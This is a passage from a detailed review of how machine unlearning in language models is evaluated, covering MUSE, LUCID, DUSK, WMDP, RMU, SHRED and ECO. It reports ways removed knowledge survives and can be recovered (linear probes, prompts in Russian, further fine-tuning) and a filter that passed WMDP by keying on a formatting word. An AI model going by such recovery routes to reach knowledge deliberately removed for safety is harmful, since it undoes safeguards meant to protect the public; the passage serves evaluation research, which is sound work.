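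Zhang, Choshen and Andreas also argue that the number of examples does not explain the variation, because forgetting was similar with 100 and with 1,000. The averages over the 19 tasks support this, at 69% with 100 examples and 65% with 1,000. But eight tasks reached 50% with 1,000 examples and none did with 100, so a larger forget set seems to help where forgetting can generalize at all. It made no visible difference on ARC Easy.

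### What predicts the difference

The forgetting method does not seem to cause this pattern. When the researchers trained on flipped labels, so that the wrong answer was always the target, the same tasks were still hard to forget. The pattern in Llama-2-7B was broadly the same in GPT-J, a slightly weaker model with 6 billion weights, and GPT-2, which has only 124 million. All three models are old, and these experiments do not show how a current model would behave.

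Difficulty does not predict forgetting either. The model forgot ARC Challenge rather than ARC Easy, which is much easier. Two other properties predicted forgetting somewhat better.

One is the model's confidence before the random labels, measured as the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The model forgot more on tasks where it was less sure. The researchers attribute this to strong preferences needing a larger change in the weights to overcome. The abstract calls confidence a weak predictor, but the conclusion says it is not predictive, so this finding deserves little weight.

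The other is how widely the questions are spread out inside the model. For each question, the researchers recorded the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word) in one of the late layers. With $h_i$ for the activations on question $i$ and $\bar{h}$ for their average over $n$ questions, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2$$

A low variance means that the model represents all the questions in much the same way. Forgetting generalized better on those tasks, which suggests that broader tasks are harder to forget. This fits the idea that forgetting spreads through shared internal features. The variance is easy to check in advance because it requires only the questions. However, the evidence is one data point for each of about 20 tasks, and the paper doesn't test changing the variance while keeping the task the same.

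The form of the answers may be a confound. RTE has the same two options for every question, so random labels might only teach the model to treat "true" and "false" as equally likely, without affecting its ability to judge entailment. ARC doesn't allow this shortcut because each question has its own answers. This would explain the results for RTE and ARC Easy, but not for ARC Challenge, which also has separate answers for each question and fell to 50%, or for MRPC, a yes/no test of whether two sentences mean the same, which kept 80%.

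None of these measures predicted which individual questions within a task the model would forget. The only pattern among individual questions was a modest link with learning order, as the questions the model learned first were usually the last it forgot.

### Forgetting that lands on other tasks

The researchers then trained a model on random labels for one task and tested it on another, for every pair of tasks. The amount of forgetting depended mostly on the task they tested and much less on the task they had tried to remove. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began answering entailment questions at random. For many tasks, training on random labels from some other task caused more forgetting than training on random labels from the task itself.

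If random labels on science questions can have much the same effect on RTE, then part of the fall to 50% on new entailment questions may reflect a fragile ability that almost any such training would upset, rather than forgetting that generalized from the entailment examples. To separate these explanations, the held-out score has to be compared with that of a control model given the same treatment on unrelated material. On ARC Easy, by contrast, a developer would fail to remove the target and would damage something else.

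Unlearning can also spill over in ways a developer wants. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a model that had unlearned how to answer requests about theft also stopped explaining how to make a bomb, though the forget set did not cover bombs. They interpret this as the model unlearning a general habit of responding harmfully. That habit is presumably much closer to a single behaviour than school science is.

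### What a probe recovers

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Here the model reads a question together with one candidate answer, and the probe uses a learned weighted sum of the activations to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers trained probes on the training questions with the true labels and tested them on the test questions. They did this before any fine-tuning, after it, and after the model was trained on random labels. The probes did about as well after forgetting as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers to new questions had become random.

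A model can pass a held-out test of forgetting while its activations still contain the information needed for the task. This is a serious weakness if the developer releases the weights, because anyone with a few hundred labelled examples could probably train a classifier on these activations to do the task. The probe result does not show that a user who can only send prompts, and so cannot access the activations, could get correct answers.

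It is also unclear how much of the skill the probe finds in the model and how much it learns from its own training examples. A model's activations hold a lot of general information about language, and a probe might learn to judge entailment from that even if the model had lost the ability. For this reason, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence about the activations only when it is compared with a baseline. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas compare the model with its own earlier versions, which shows that random labels removed little that a probe can use. They do not compare it with a model that never had the skill, and it is hard to say how anyone would make one.

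The comparison is possible for image classifiers because a developer can leave a whole class of pictures out of training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) did this with a standard set of small photographs and probed networks from seven unlearning methods alongside the original and retrained models. Several methods brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a probe on the same networks could still identify the class well. The paper treats probing as a sanity check, not a complete test of whether a network matches the retrained one.

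Facts are easier to probe cleanly than skills. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and tested whether it could write out the answers to the rest. It still recovered knowledge on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. A decoder can learn the style of TOFU answers from its training half, but it cannot work out an invented author's birthplace from questions about other people, so a correct answer has to come mostly from the unlearned model. Overlap between questions about the same author weakens this inference a little. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, the researchers ranked the candidate next words at each layer of an unlearned model, without training a decoder, and sometimes found the correct answer in the middle layers.

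### Skill unlearning since 2024

Zhang (2025) presented the same findings again in an MIT master's thesis with the same title, so the thesis is not a replication. Other groups have reported much better generalization for skills using different methods.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) used the training questions of two datasets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks), as forget sets and tested on the separate test questions. The stronger of its methods, Key Space Detection, records the network's activations on the forget questions and draws a box around them, centred on their average and extending a set number of standard deviations in every direction. If a new question's activations fall inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid." For most of the skills tested, performance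 fell by over 80% on the target skill and by less than 10% on other skills and general knowledge.

The box works because questions that need the same skill cluster together. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the maths questions, and one of 20 still contained no coding questions. This agrees with the MIT result on variance, where forgetting carried over to new questions when the questions lay close together. But the method does not change the weights, much like the name filter on TOFU, so it detects maths questions and provides little evidence about whether a model can be trained to lose maths. The test questions also come from the same dataset as the forget set and share its style, so a maths problem in a very different form might fall outside the box.

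*Reveal and Release* (2025) trained the model itself, using programs the model wrote in response to MBPP prompts as the forget set and GSM8K as the retain set. On test problems with an enlarged set of checks, the share of programs that worked fell to zero, while the model kept its maths ability. This is a far more complete result than most of those with random labels, but the test is also easier to fail. A program with one broken line scores nothing, so a model could fail every problem and still be able to pick the better of two programs, the kind of choice that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested.

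## The MUSE benchmark: questions written from the forgotten documents

When a copyright holder wants a model to forget a novel, the forget set is the text of the novel rather than a list of questions and answers, so the evaluator has to write the test questions. The novel contains a finite number of facts, as TOFU's author profiles do, but nobody has listed them, so the evaluator also has to choose which ones to ask about.

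### Three hundred prompts about Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget J.K. Rowling's novels. Their forget set was the books plus about half as much synthetic text discussing them. They used GPT-4 to help compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms and generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the books, because words that became more probable in that copy were likely to be specific to the novels. They used the dictionary and the second copy to estimate which word a model that had never seen the books would predict at each position, then fine-tuned the original model to predict that word instead.

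For the test, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts, each from a 300-word passage drawn at random from the novels. A "familiarity" score, which gave most weight to completions containing details unique to the novels, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Eldan and Russinovich warned that prompts like these could miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and released the model so that others could try. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model still identified Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian.

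Anyone could learn those answers from an encyclopaedia, and the same is true of the few leaks that Eldan and Russinovich themselves found. They did not have the training data, so they could not retrain the model without the novels, and nobody knows what familiarity score the retrained model would have had.

### How MUSE builds its tests

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing reference. The benchmark has two corpora, News and Books. In News, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles published after August 2023, and the retain set is other BBC articles. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens), and the retain set is articles from a fan-run wiki about them.

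For each corpus, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on both the forget and retain sets and a reference model on the retain set alone. They chose starting models that had not been trained on the forget set. Llama-2-7B, used for News, came out before the articles did, and the pretraining data of ICLM-7B, used for Books, did not contain the novels.

The verbatim test gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one. This is same-item testing, because the unlearning method trained on that passage. The knowledge test consists of questions that the researchers produced in three steps.

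1. They cut the forget set into excerpts of 2,048 tokens.
2. They picked an excerpt at random and had GPT-4 write a question that nobody could answer from common knowledge alone, with a short answer copied word for word from the excerpt.
3. They discarded any pair whose answer did not appear verbatim in the excerpt.

One News question asks who will moderate a Twitter Spaces event with Ron DeSantis, and the answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". Unlearning trains the model on the article but never on the question, so the question is held out. It is still closely tied to the forget set because every answer is in the text. A separately written exam, like WMDP's, or a test on fan fiction is less closely tied to it.

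### Verbatim recall and question answering

Lee and colleagues scored both tests by word overlap, from 0 to 100. The table gives results for three of their eight methods. Two are versions of NPO, one that also trains normally on retain-set text and one that keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's. The third is a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method.

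| Corpus | Model | Verbatim recall | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News | Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News | NPO, retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| News | NPO, predictions kept close | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| News | Simplified Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
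| Books | Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books | NPO, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Books | NPO, predictions kept close | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Books | Simplified Harry Potter method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

NPO with retain-set training almost eliminated verbatim recall of the news articles, but the model lost only 9 points on questions about them. If the removal score is calculated with the retrained model as the reference instead of chance, it is 152% for verbatim recall and 30% for questions. A score above 100% is a problem because the model now assigns the articles a far lower probability than a model never trained on them would. Lee and colleagues count this as a privacy leak, since it can reveal that the articles were in the training data.

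The simplified Harry Potter method had a similar gap on Books, with removal scores of 96% and 12%. Its 95% confidence interval on the questions runs from 48.6 to 62.8, which includes the score before unlearning, so it may have removed no knowledge. This is not a fair test of the original method, because the simplified version uses the extra-trained copy of the model without the dictionary, and Eldan and Russinovich had already found that this setup failed on some very basic prompts.

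The gap does not always appear. On News, the same simplified method lowered the question score well below the reference, but it also halved the score on retained articles. On Books, NPO with retain-set training brought both forget scores to zero but badly damaged the model. The News runs of the two NPO versions are better evidence that the ability to answer questions can be harder to remove than verbatim recall, because the model kept most of its retained knowledge. The version that kept predictions close removed 84% of the excess verbatim recall, but only 48% of the excess on questions.

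These figures are a poor basis for ranking methods. Lee and colleagues stopped each run when its score on retained text fell below the reference's, or after ten passes through the data, so on News, plain gradient ascent had one pass and NPO with retain-set training had ten. *Forget What Comes Next* points out that a single saved model shows only one point on the trade-off between forgetting and general performance, and that the choice of point can change which method looks best. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a verbatim score of 54.4 on Books for what appears to be the same version of NPO that scored 17.0 in the original paper.

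### Passages that no question reaches

*Leak@$k$* (2025) describes MUSE's News test as having 100 questions on the forget set. The News forget set divides into about 390 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each, so at least 290 have no question. The unlearning method trained on those excerpts too, but the test provides no direct evidence of its effect on them.

A held-out question on a passage the test covered therefore checks something different from a question on a passage it skipped. If the model still names David Sacks, forgetting the article's wording has not carried over to answering questions about it. A question about a skipped article shows whether the result on the sampled articles holds for the rest. A method could pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, it forgot prominent stories more thoroughly than minor ones.

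Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured this coverage fact by fact. Their system, LUCID, uses a language model trained to extract relations to turn each corpus into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is one fact, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". LUCID extracted 24,763 facts from the News forget set and 41,123 from Books. They counted a fact as covered if the two things it links both appeared in MUSE's questions. By that count, the questions cover 193 facts in News (0.8%) and 2,922 in Books (7.1%).

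Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that even these figures overstate coverage, because a question can mention two characters without asking how they are related. A hundred questions can hardly test 2,922 facts. If each question tests one fact, coverage is about 0.4% in News and 0.2% in Books. The total number of facts is also uncertain, because a manual check found that only 76% of the extracted News facts and 61% of the Books facts were accurate.

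A score can be accurate even when the questions cover little of the corpus, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the average opinion of a whole electorate. MUSE's excerpts are a random sample, so its average should be roughly right for the kind of question that GPT-4 tends to write, with an error of about 7 points either way. Coverage matters much more to a developer who needs to know that nothing leaks. If a model leaks nothing on 100 random questions, its leak rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean more than 1,000 facts across the Books corpus.

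### What a larger question set changed

LUCID first deletes the facts that also appear in the retain set. It then has DeepSeek-V3, another language model, write up to five questions from each remaining fact and its source passage. This produced 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books. Jiang and colleagues used both MUSE's questions and their own to test models unlearned with MUSE's default settings. The table shows how many answers contained every word of the reference answer, with the change from before unlearning in brackets.

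| Model | News, MUSE | News, LUCID | Books, MUSE | Books, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 | 25 | 4,729 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close | 18 (−45%) | 3,702 (−21%) | 6 (−76%) | 3,490 (−26%) |
| NPO, predictions kept close | 19 (−42%) | 3,780 (−19%) | 4 (−84%) | 3,447 (−27%) |
| NPO, retain-set training | 27 (−18%) | 4,454 (−5%) | 0 (−100%) | 1,435 (−70%) |
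| Task vector | 33 (0%) | 4,853 (+4%) | 25 (0%) | 4,700 (−1%) |

(The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.)

The methods ranked in nearly the same order on MUSE's questions and LUCID's, but the apparent amount of forgetting differed. On Books, the two methods that kept predictions close seemed to remove about four-fifths of the leaks when tested with MUSE's questions and about a quarter when tested with LUCID's. That difference is too large to be sampling error. On News, the drop from 45% to 21% could partly be noise, since it is based on 33 answers.

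Jiang and colleagues describe the rise from 33 to 4,688 detected cases in the original News model as a 142-fold increase in detection power, but LUCID asked about 700 times as many questions, and the model answered a smaller proportion of them correctly (6.7% against 33%). The number of questions also matters for NPO with retain-set training on Books. Its 1,435 leaks are 1.3% of the questions, and at that rate a random set of 100 would show no leaks more than a quarter of the time, so this result may not conflict with finding no leaks in a set of 100.

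The new questions may also be easier to answer without the documents. MUSE instructed GPT-4 not to write questions that common knowledge could answer. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the LUCID paper, includes a prompt with no such rule. The prompt's example question asks which denomination begins Lent on Clean Monday, and a language model could know that the answer is Greek Orthodox without any of the forgotten documents. If many of LUCID's questions are like this, unlearning should leave those answers intact, which would make the reductions look small. The size of this effect is unknown because Jiang and colleagues did not test a retrained reference.

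They also used a classifier to count responses that agree in meaning with the reference. By that count, NPO with retain-set training raised leaks on MUSE's 100 Books questions from 15 to 34, although none of its answers matched the full reference wording. The classifier probably accepted some broken output, so the word-matching counts are safer.

### Facts that ought to survive

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with an unlearned model that can no longer name the new head of the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, but still gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. If an article in the retain set also includes the year, the retrained reference model would give it too, so the answer is not a leak.

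LUCID found that about a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. Deleting the questions about these shared facts removed 45% of the 126,224 News questions but 71% to 73% of the apparent leaks, depending on the method. After gradient ascent with predictions kept close, for example, the model answered about 17% of the deleted questions correctly and 5% of the others. This gap is consistent with the retain set helping the model keep the shared facts, though the model may also have known those facts better to begin with.

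Including the shared facts also raised the models' average word-overlap scores by 20% to 26%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluations may overestimate unlearning, but this error makes unlearning look less successful, because it raises scores on the forget questions. Their method for deleting shared facts is approximate. It removes a fact only if the same link appears in both graphs, so it misses shared facts that the extraction model recorded differently and facts that the tested models learned in pretraining.

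Comparing the total with a retrained reference handles both cases, but it can hide a serious failure. For example, a hypothetical test might have 100 questions, with 70 about facts found only in the forgotten articles and 30 about facts that retained articles also report.

| Model | Forget-only facts (of 70) | Shared facts (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56 | 27 | 83 |
| Retrained reference | 7 | 27 | 34 |
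| Unlearned model A | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Unlearned model B | 30 | 5 | 35 |

Model A behaves almost exactly as it should, but model B retains 30 of the facts it was meant to lose and has lost most of the facts it was meant to keep. Measured against the reference, the removal score on the forget-only facts is 96% for A and 53% for B. An evaluator who looked only at total scores would miss this difference, rejecting both unlearned models if they expected a score near zero and accepting both if they compared the totals with the reference. Deleting the shared questions would reveal that B retains facts it should have lost, but the evaluator would need to score those questions separately to see that B has also lost facts it should have kept.

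Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the *DUSK* benchmark around this separation. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 that appear in no other. When a method unlearns one document, the model should lose that document's wording and the facts about its 12 professors, but keep the facts about the 60 shared ones. Most of the nine methods they tested could remove the wording, but often failed to remove the document's own facts without damaging the shared ones.

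## The WMDP benchmark: a forget corpus and a separately written exam

Unlike MUSE, which takes its questions from documents, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) starts with a subject. Li and colleagues had specialists write an exam to measure whether a language model knows things that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For two of these three subjects, they also supplied documents to use as the forget set. How closely the exam matches those documents depends on where each came from.

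### The exam

The exam has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. The specialists worked out the stages an attacker would have to go through in each field, then wrote questions about the knowledge those stages require. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

Because anyone can download the exam, it must not be a source of dangerous information. Li and colleagues therefore aimed to test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one part of it, and they expect that removing this knowledge will also remove much of the hazardous knowledge. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for the same reason, and the team took legal advice on US export controls. A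 low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan.

The benchmark has no retrained reference model, because it tests ordinary pretrained models and nobody can say which training documents were the source of their knowledge about viruses. The goal is knowledge-level unlearning, and success means accuracy near 25% on the exam with little loss elsewhere. Li and colleagues assume that an unlearning method has no access to the exam questions, because they want methods that can remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples of it.

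### Two corpora with different origins

The biology forget corpus contains research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including papers that the question writers used. Some of the answers should therefore be in the documents, as in MUSE, but a specialist wrote each question and did not have to copy the answer word for word.

The cybersecurity corpus covers the exam's topics, but the question writers did not draw on it. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation, for about twenty hacking-related phrases. A language model, Mixtral, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed technical content on hacking it contained, and they kept only passages rated 9 or 10. This filter favours step-by-step instructions and rejects textbooks that merely discuss the subject.

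The exam also tests abilities that no document could supply. Three of its eight cybersecurity categories, 881 questions in total, require the model to interpret program code or network traffic. This is closer to the skills that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tried to remove than to recalling a fact from a web page.

WMDP has no forget corpus for chemistry. Li and colleagues use its chemistry questions only to measure what a model knows, because they doubt that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

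The exam was written separately, but the team chose both corpora to fit it, matching the biology papers to the sources of the questions and the GitHub searches to their topics. A developer who wanted to remove some other subject would have to choose documents without an exam to match. Later researchers have tried machine-written texts as forget sets for WMDP in place of these corpora.

### What RMU removed

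Li and colleagues developed RMU for this benchmark. The method takes the model's activations at one layer and, for each passage in the forget corpus, minimises

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $M(t)$ is the vector of activations at token $t$, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ sets how far to push along it. A second term, multiplied by a large weight, penalises any change to the activations on retain-set text. The training adjusts only three layers. Once the activations on hazardous text have grown large in an arbitrary direction, the later layers can no longer make sense of them.

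The formula does not use the next word of the passage or any correct answer. RMU treats every token of a biology paper alike, so it cannot single out the facts the paper reports.

The researchers used general encyclopaedia text as the retain set. They had also assembled retain corpora on ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text risked restoring knowledge the model had just unlearned.

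The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The last column is the removal score, with chance at 25%.

| Test | Before | After RMU | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| WMDP chemistry (no corpus) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
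| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |

Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, gave similar results, with removal scores of 82% to 89% on biology and 79% to 84% on cybersecurity. RMU never trained on an exam question, so these scores reflect substantial forgetting on held-out questions. The unchanged chemistry score shows that the model had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

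Unlearning also removed knowledge that was meant to be kept. Zephyr lost almost all of its above-chance accuracy on introductory virology and half of it on computer security. Li and colleagues call this a failure of precision and suggest that the retain corpora they didn't use might help.

Three older methods did worse. SCRUB lowered Zephyr's biology score to 43.8%, SSD to 50.2% and LLMU only to 59.5%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by 7 to 17 points. All three also lowered the chemistry score, by 4 to 12 points, which suggests general damage to the model. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that SCRUB performs poorly when most of the relevant training data is missing from the forget set, as it surely is here. Their comparison also puts LLMU at a disadvantage, because they cut each text to 200 characters before running LLMU.

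Unlike TOFU, WMDP does not include questions on the forget corpus itself, so there is no same-item score and no generalization gap to calculate. If the exam score stays high after unlearning, it can't show whether the method failed to remove the contents of the corpus or removed them and changed little else.

Li and colleagues also supply a second set of materials, built around MMLU. Their forget corpora are paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks on economics, law and physics, with most of the equations and exercises left out, and they tested on the MMLU questions in those subjects. After they applied RMU with the physics corpus, accuracy fell sharply on high-school and college physics and changed little on mathematics. Several members of the WMDP team had also helped to create MMLU, so the exam and the choice of textbooks are not fully independent. School physics courses also cover much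 the same material everywhere, so most of the facts in the exam probably appear in the textbooks.

### How much of the exam the corpora contain

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the WMDP exam and its corpora overlap. They extracted the words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding common function words, and checked whether any appeared in the corresponding corpus.

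| Subject | Questions | A keyword from the question is in the corpus | A keyword from the correct answer is in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

The third column is almost uninformative, because any long text on a subject will contain some of the words in a question about it. The fourth is consistent with what Li and colleagues say about where the corpora came from. By this count, more than half of the cybersecurity answers do not appear in the documents at all.

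Even a match may not mean that the document covers what the question tests. Hu and colleagues compared the first five cybersecurity questions that had a match with the passages where the matching words occurred. Four matches were accidental. In one, the shared word was "address", which meant a location in a computer's memory in the question and the identifier of a network card in the document. In another, "downloads" occurred in the document only as part of web links. A third question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to calculate. The fifth overlap was genuine but partial, because the document shows how to use a command with one setting and the question asks about the same command with another.

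From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus could have taught a model the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity exam. The evidence for this estimate is thin. They checked the first five matches instead of a random sample, and one genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%. A fifth of 46.1% is also only 9%, slightly below their range. They call 46.1% an upper bound, but the true share could be higher, because their method misses answers that the corpus gives in different words and answers made up of short words, even if the corpus explains them in full.

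The biology figure is also less certain than it looks. Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of the biology matches, and research papers on viruses share many long technical terms. Running the same count on the wrong options would help test the figure. If words from wrong answers also appear in the biology corpus 90% of the time, then the 92.9% figure is not evidence that the papers contain the right answers. Still, specialists wrote the questions from papers that are included in the biology corpus, which is an independent reason to expect real overlap.

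### Methods that act only on what the corpus contains

Hu and colleagues did this analysis to explain a poor result of their own. Their method, SHRED, works on individual words in the forget set.

1. The original model reads each forget text, and the researchers record the probability it gives to every token.
2. They select the least probable tokens, half of them by default. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms.
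3. For the selected positions they construct a target in which the actual token has zero probability. At all other positions the target is the original model's own prediction.
4. They train the model to match these targets.

SHRED needs no retain set, because the positions it leaves untouched preserve the model's general language ability. But a fact that never occurs in the forget set has no position and no target, so SHRED can affect it only through features the fact shares with something in that set.

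On the cybersecurity exam, SHRED lowered Zephyr's accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. More aggressive settings lowered it further, but the model's general ability collapsed. Zephyr starts 19 points above chance, so a drop of 3 to 5 points gives a removal score of 16% to 26%, compared with 83% for RMU.

Suppose the corpus contains the answers to a share $q$ of the questions, the model knows these as well as it knows the rest, and a method of this kind reduces exactly these to guessing. Accuracy then falls by $q \times (44 - 25)$ points, and the removal score equals $q$. With $q$ at 10% to 15%, the fall is 2 to 3 points, slightly less than SHRED achieved. Even if the model had known every one of those answers, accuracy could fall by at most 11 points, but RMU lowered it by 15.8. Unless the overlap is much larger than Hu and colleagues estimate, RMU must have affected many questions whose answers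 are not in the corpus.

They conclude that the cybersecurity exam measures ability in the field rather than memory of the corpus, and that a low score can come from removed knowledge or from wider disruption. They criticize RMU for damaging answers the corpus never contained, but for Li and colleagues that is the purpose of the benchmark. Hu and colleagues describe WMDP as based on the assumption that models acquired the tested knowledge from the forget corpus, whereas Li and colleagues present the corpus as a limited sample of a field that the method should remove as a whole. SHRED's result is a weakness if the goal is to remove knowledge of the field, and proper behaviour if the goal is to remove only what the documents say.

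They could have tested their explanation on biology, where the overlap is twice as high. If SHRED failed on cybersecurity because the corpus lacks the answers, it should do much better on biology. But they report a WMDP result only for cybersecurity, so it remains possible that SHRED is weak at removing broad knowledge whatever the overlap.

RMU seems to respond to the subject of a text rather than erase the facts in it. Its removal scores on biology and cybersecurity are nearly equal, at 84% and 83%, although the two corpora relate to the exam very differently. A method that erased the facts in the documents should have removed more where the corpus contained more of the facts on the exam.

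Thaker and colleagues found direct evidence for this. They took MMLU questions, which an unlearned model should still answer, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the biology corpus. Accuracy on college biology dropped by 2% in the original model and by 20% in the model unlearned with RMU. Across all MMLU subjects, it dropped by 12% and 27%, respectively. This sensitivity to terms from the forgotten subject may help RMU pass the exam, where most questions are full of them.

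Such a mechanism need not remove anything. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it. Linear probes trained on half of the exam and tested on the other half did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggests real removal. But when they trained an unlearned Mistral-7B model further on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its exam performance recovered. If, as Hu and colleagues estimate, the corpus holds the answers to only a small part of the exam, the further training can't have retaught most of the answers, so they must have survived in the weights. The retraining experiment used an earlier version of the method, which Li and colleagues say performed the same as RMU.

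### Unlearning on the exam itself

Running the unlearning method on the exam questions removes the mismatch between corpus and exam, since those questions are exactly what the model will have to fail. But it also turns WMDP into a same-item test.

Unlike a TOFU forget set, the WMDP questions are only a sample of what the model should forget, and an unusual one, because experts selected them for being safe to publish. A method that removed only the answers to the 1,273 biology questions would bring the model's score down to chance (25%), but the model would keep the hazardous knowledge that the questions stand in for. The exam is a good proxy only if the method lowers the score by removing knowledge of the subject itself.

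ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions, shows how badly this design can go wrong. When the classifier flags a question, ECO corrupts the numerical form in which the question enters the model, so that the answer comes out wrong. Its designers trained the WMDP classifier on the questions and ignored the corpora. According to Thaker and colleagues, the classifier learned to detect the word "college", which has nothing to do with weapons. The standard software for running such exams starts every question with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about a topic. For the MMLU questions, which the model should still answer, the topic was generally a "college" subject, such as college biology. For the WMDP questions it never was, and the classifier separated the two kinds perfectly by this word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse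 than chance.

A user who types a question does not add that line, so ECO's classifier would have been useless against the people the benchmark is meant to guard against. Thaker and colleagues examined the first version of the ECO paper, from June 2024, and later versions may differ. They stress that they are criticizing the benchmark's structure, which rewards this kind of solution, and not ECO in particular.

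The design also makes comparisons unreliable. ECO trained on the WMDP questions and RMU never saw them, but a reader can't tell this from a table of their WMDP scores. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, although the benchmark's creators warned that this "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

### Separate questions from the same exam

A compromise is to use some of the exam questions for unlearning and the others for testing. Thaker and colleagues did this with a classifier they built on Llama-2-7B, which sorts questions into hazardous and harmless. They trained one version on all the WMDP questions and another on a separate portion of them. The table compares their results with Li and colleagues' figures for Zephyr before and after unlearning with RMU.

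| System | Trained on | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | Forget corpora | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Classifier | All exam questions | 32.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| Classifier | Separate exam questions | 31.7% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 49.4% | 54.1% |

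The classifier did no worse on questions it had not seen, so there is no sign that it merely memorised its training questions. On biology, the removal score was 80% when it was trained on all the questions and 83% when it was trained on separate ones. The second version also lost more on MMLU, so its slightly higher score may come from flagging more questions of every kind.

On cybersecurity, both versions did badly, with removal scores of 18% and 22%. The classifier did no better when it had all the questions to learn from (second row from the bottom), so a failure to generalize doesn't explain its low score on new questions (bottom row). Many of these questions consist of program code, and hazardous code may be hard to tell from ordinary code. WMDP's usual design, which uses documents for unlearning and a separate exam for testing, doesn't provide a score for a classifier that has learned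 from all the questions.

The classifier also did as well as RMU on the biology exam while keeping nearly all of the model's virology performance, which RMU had destroyed. However, because it is a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged, it offers no protection once somebody has the weights.

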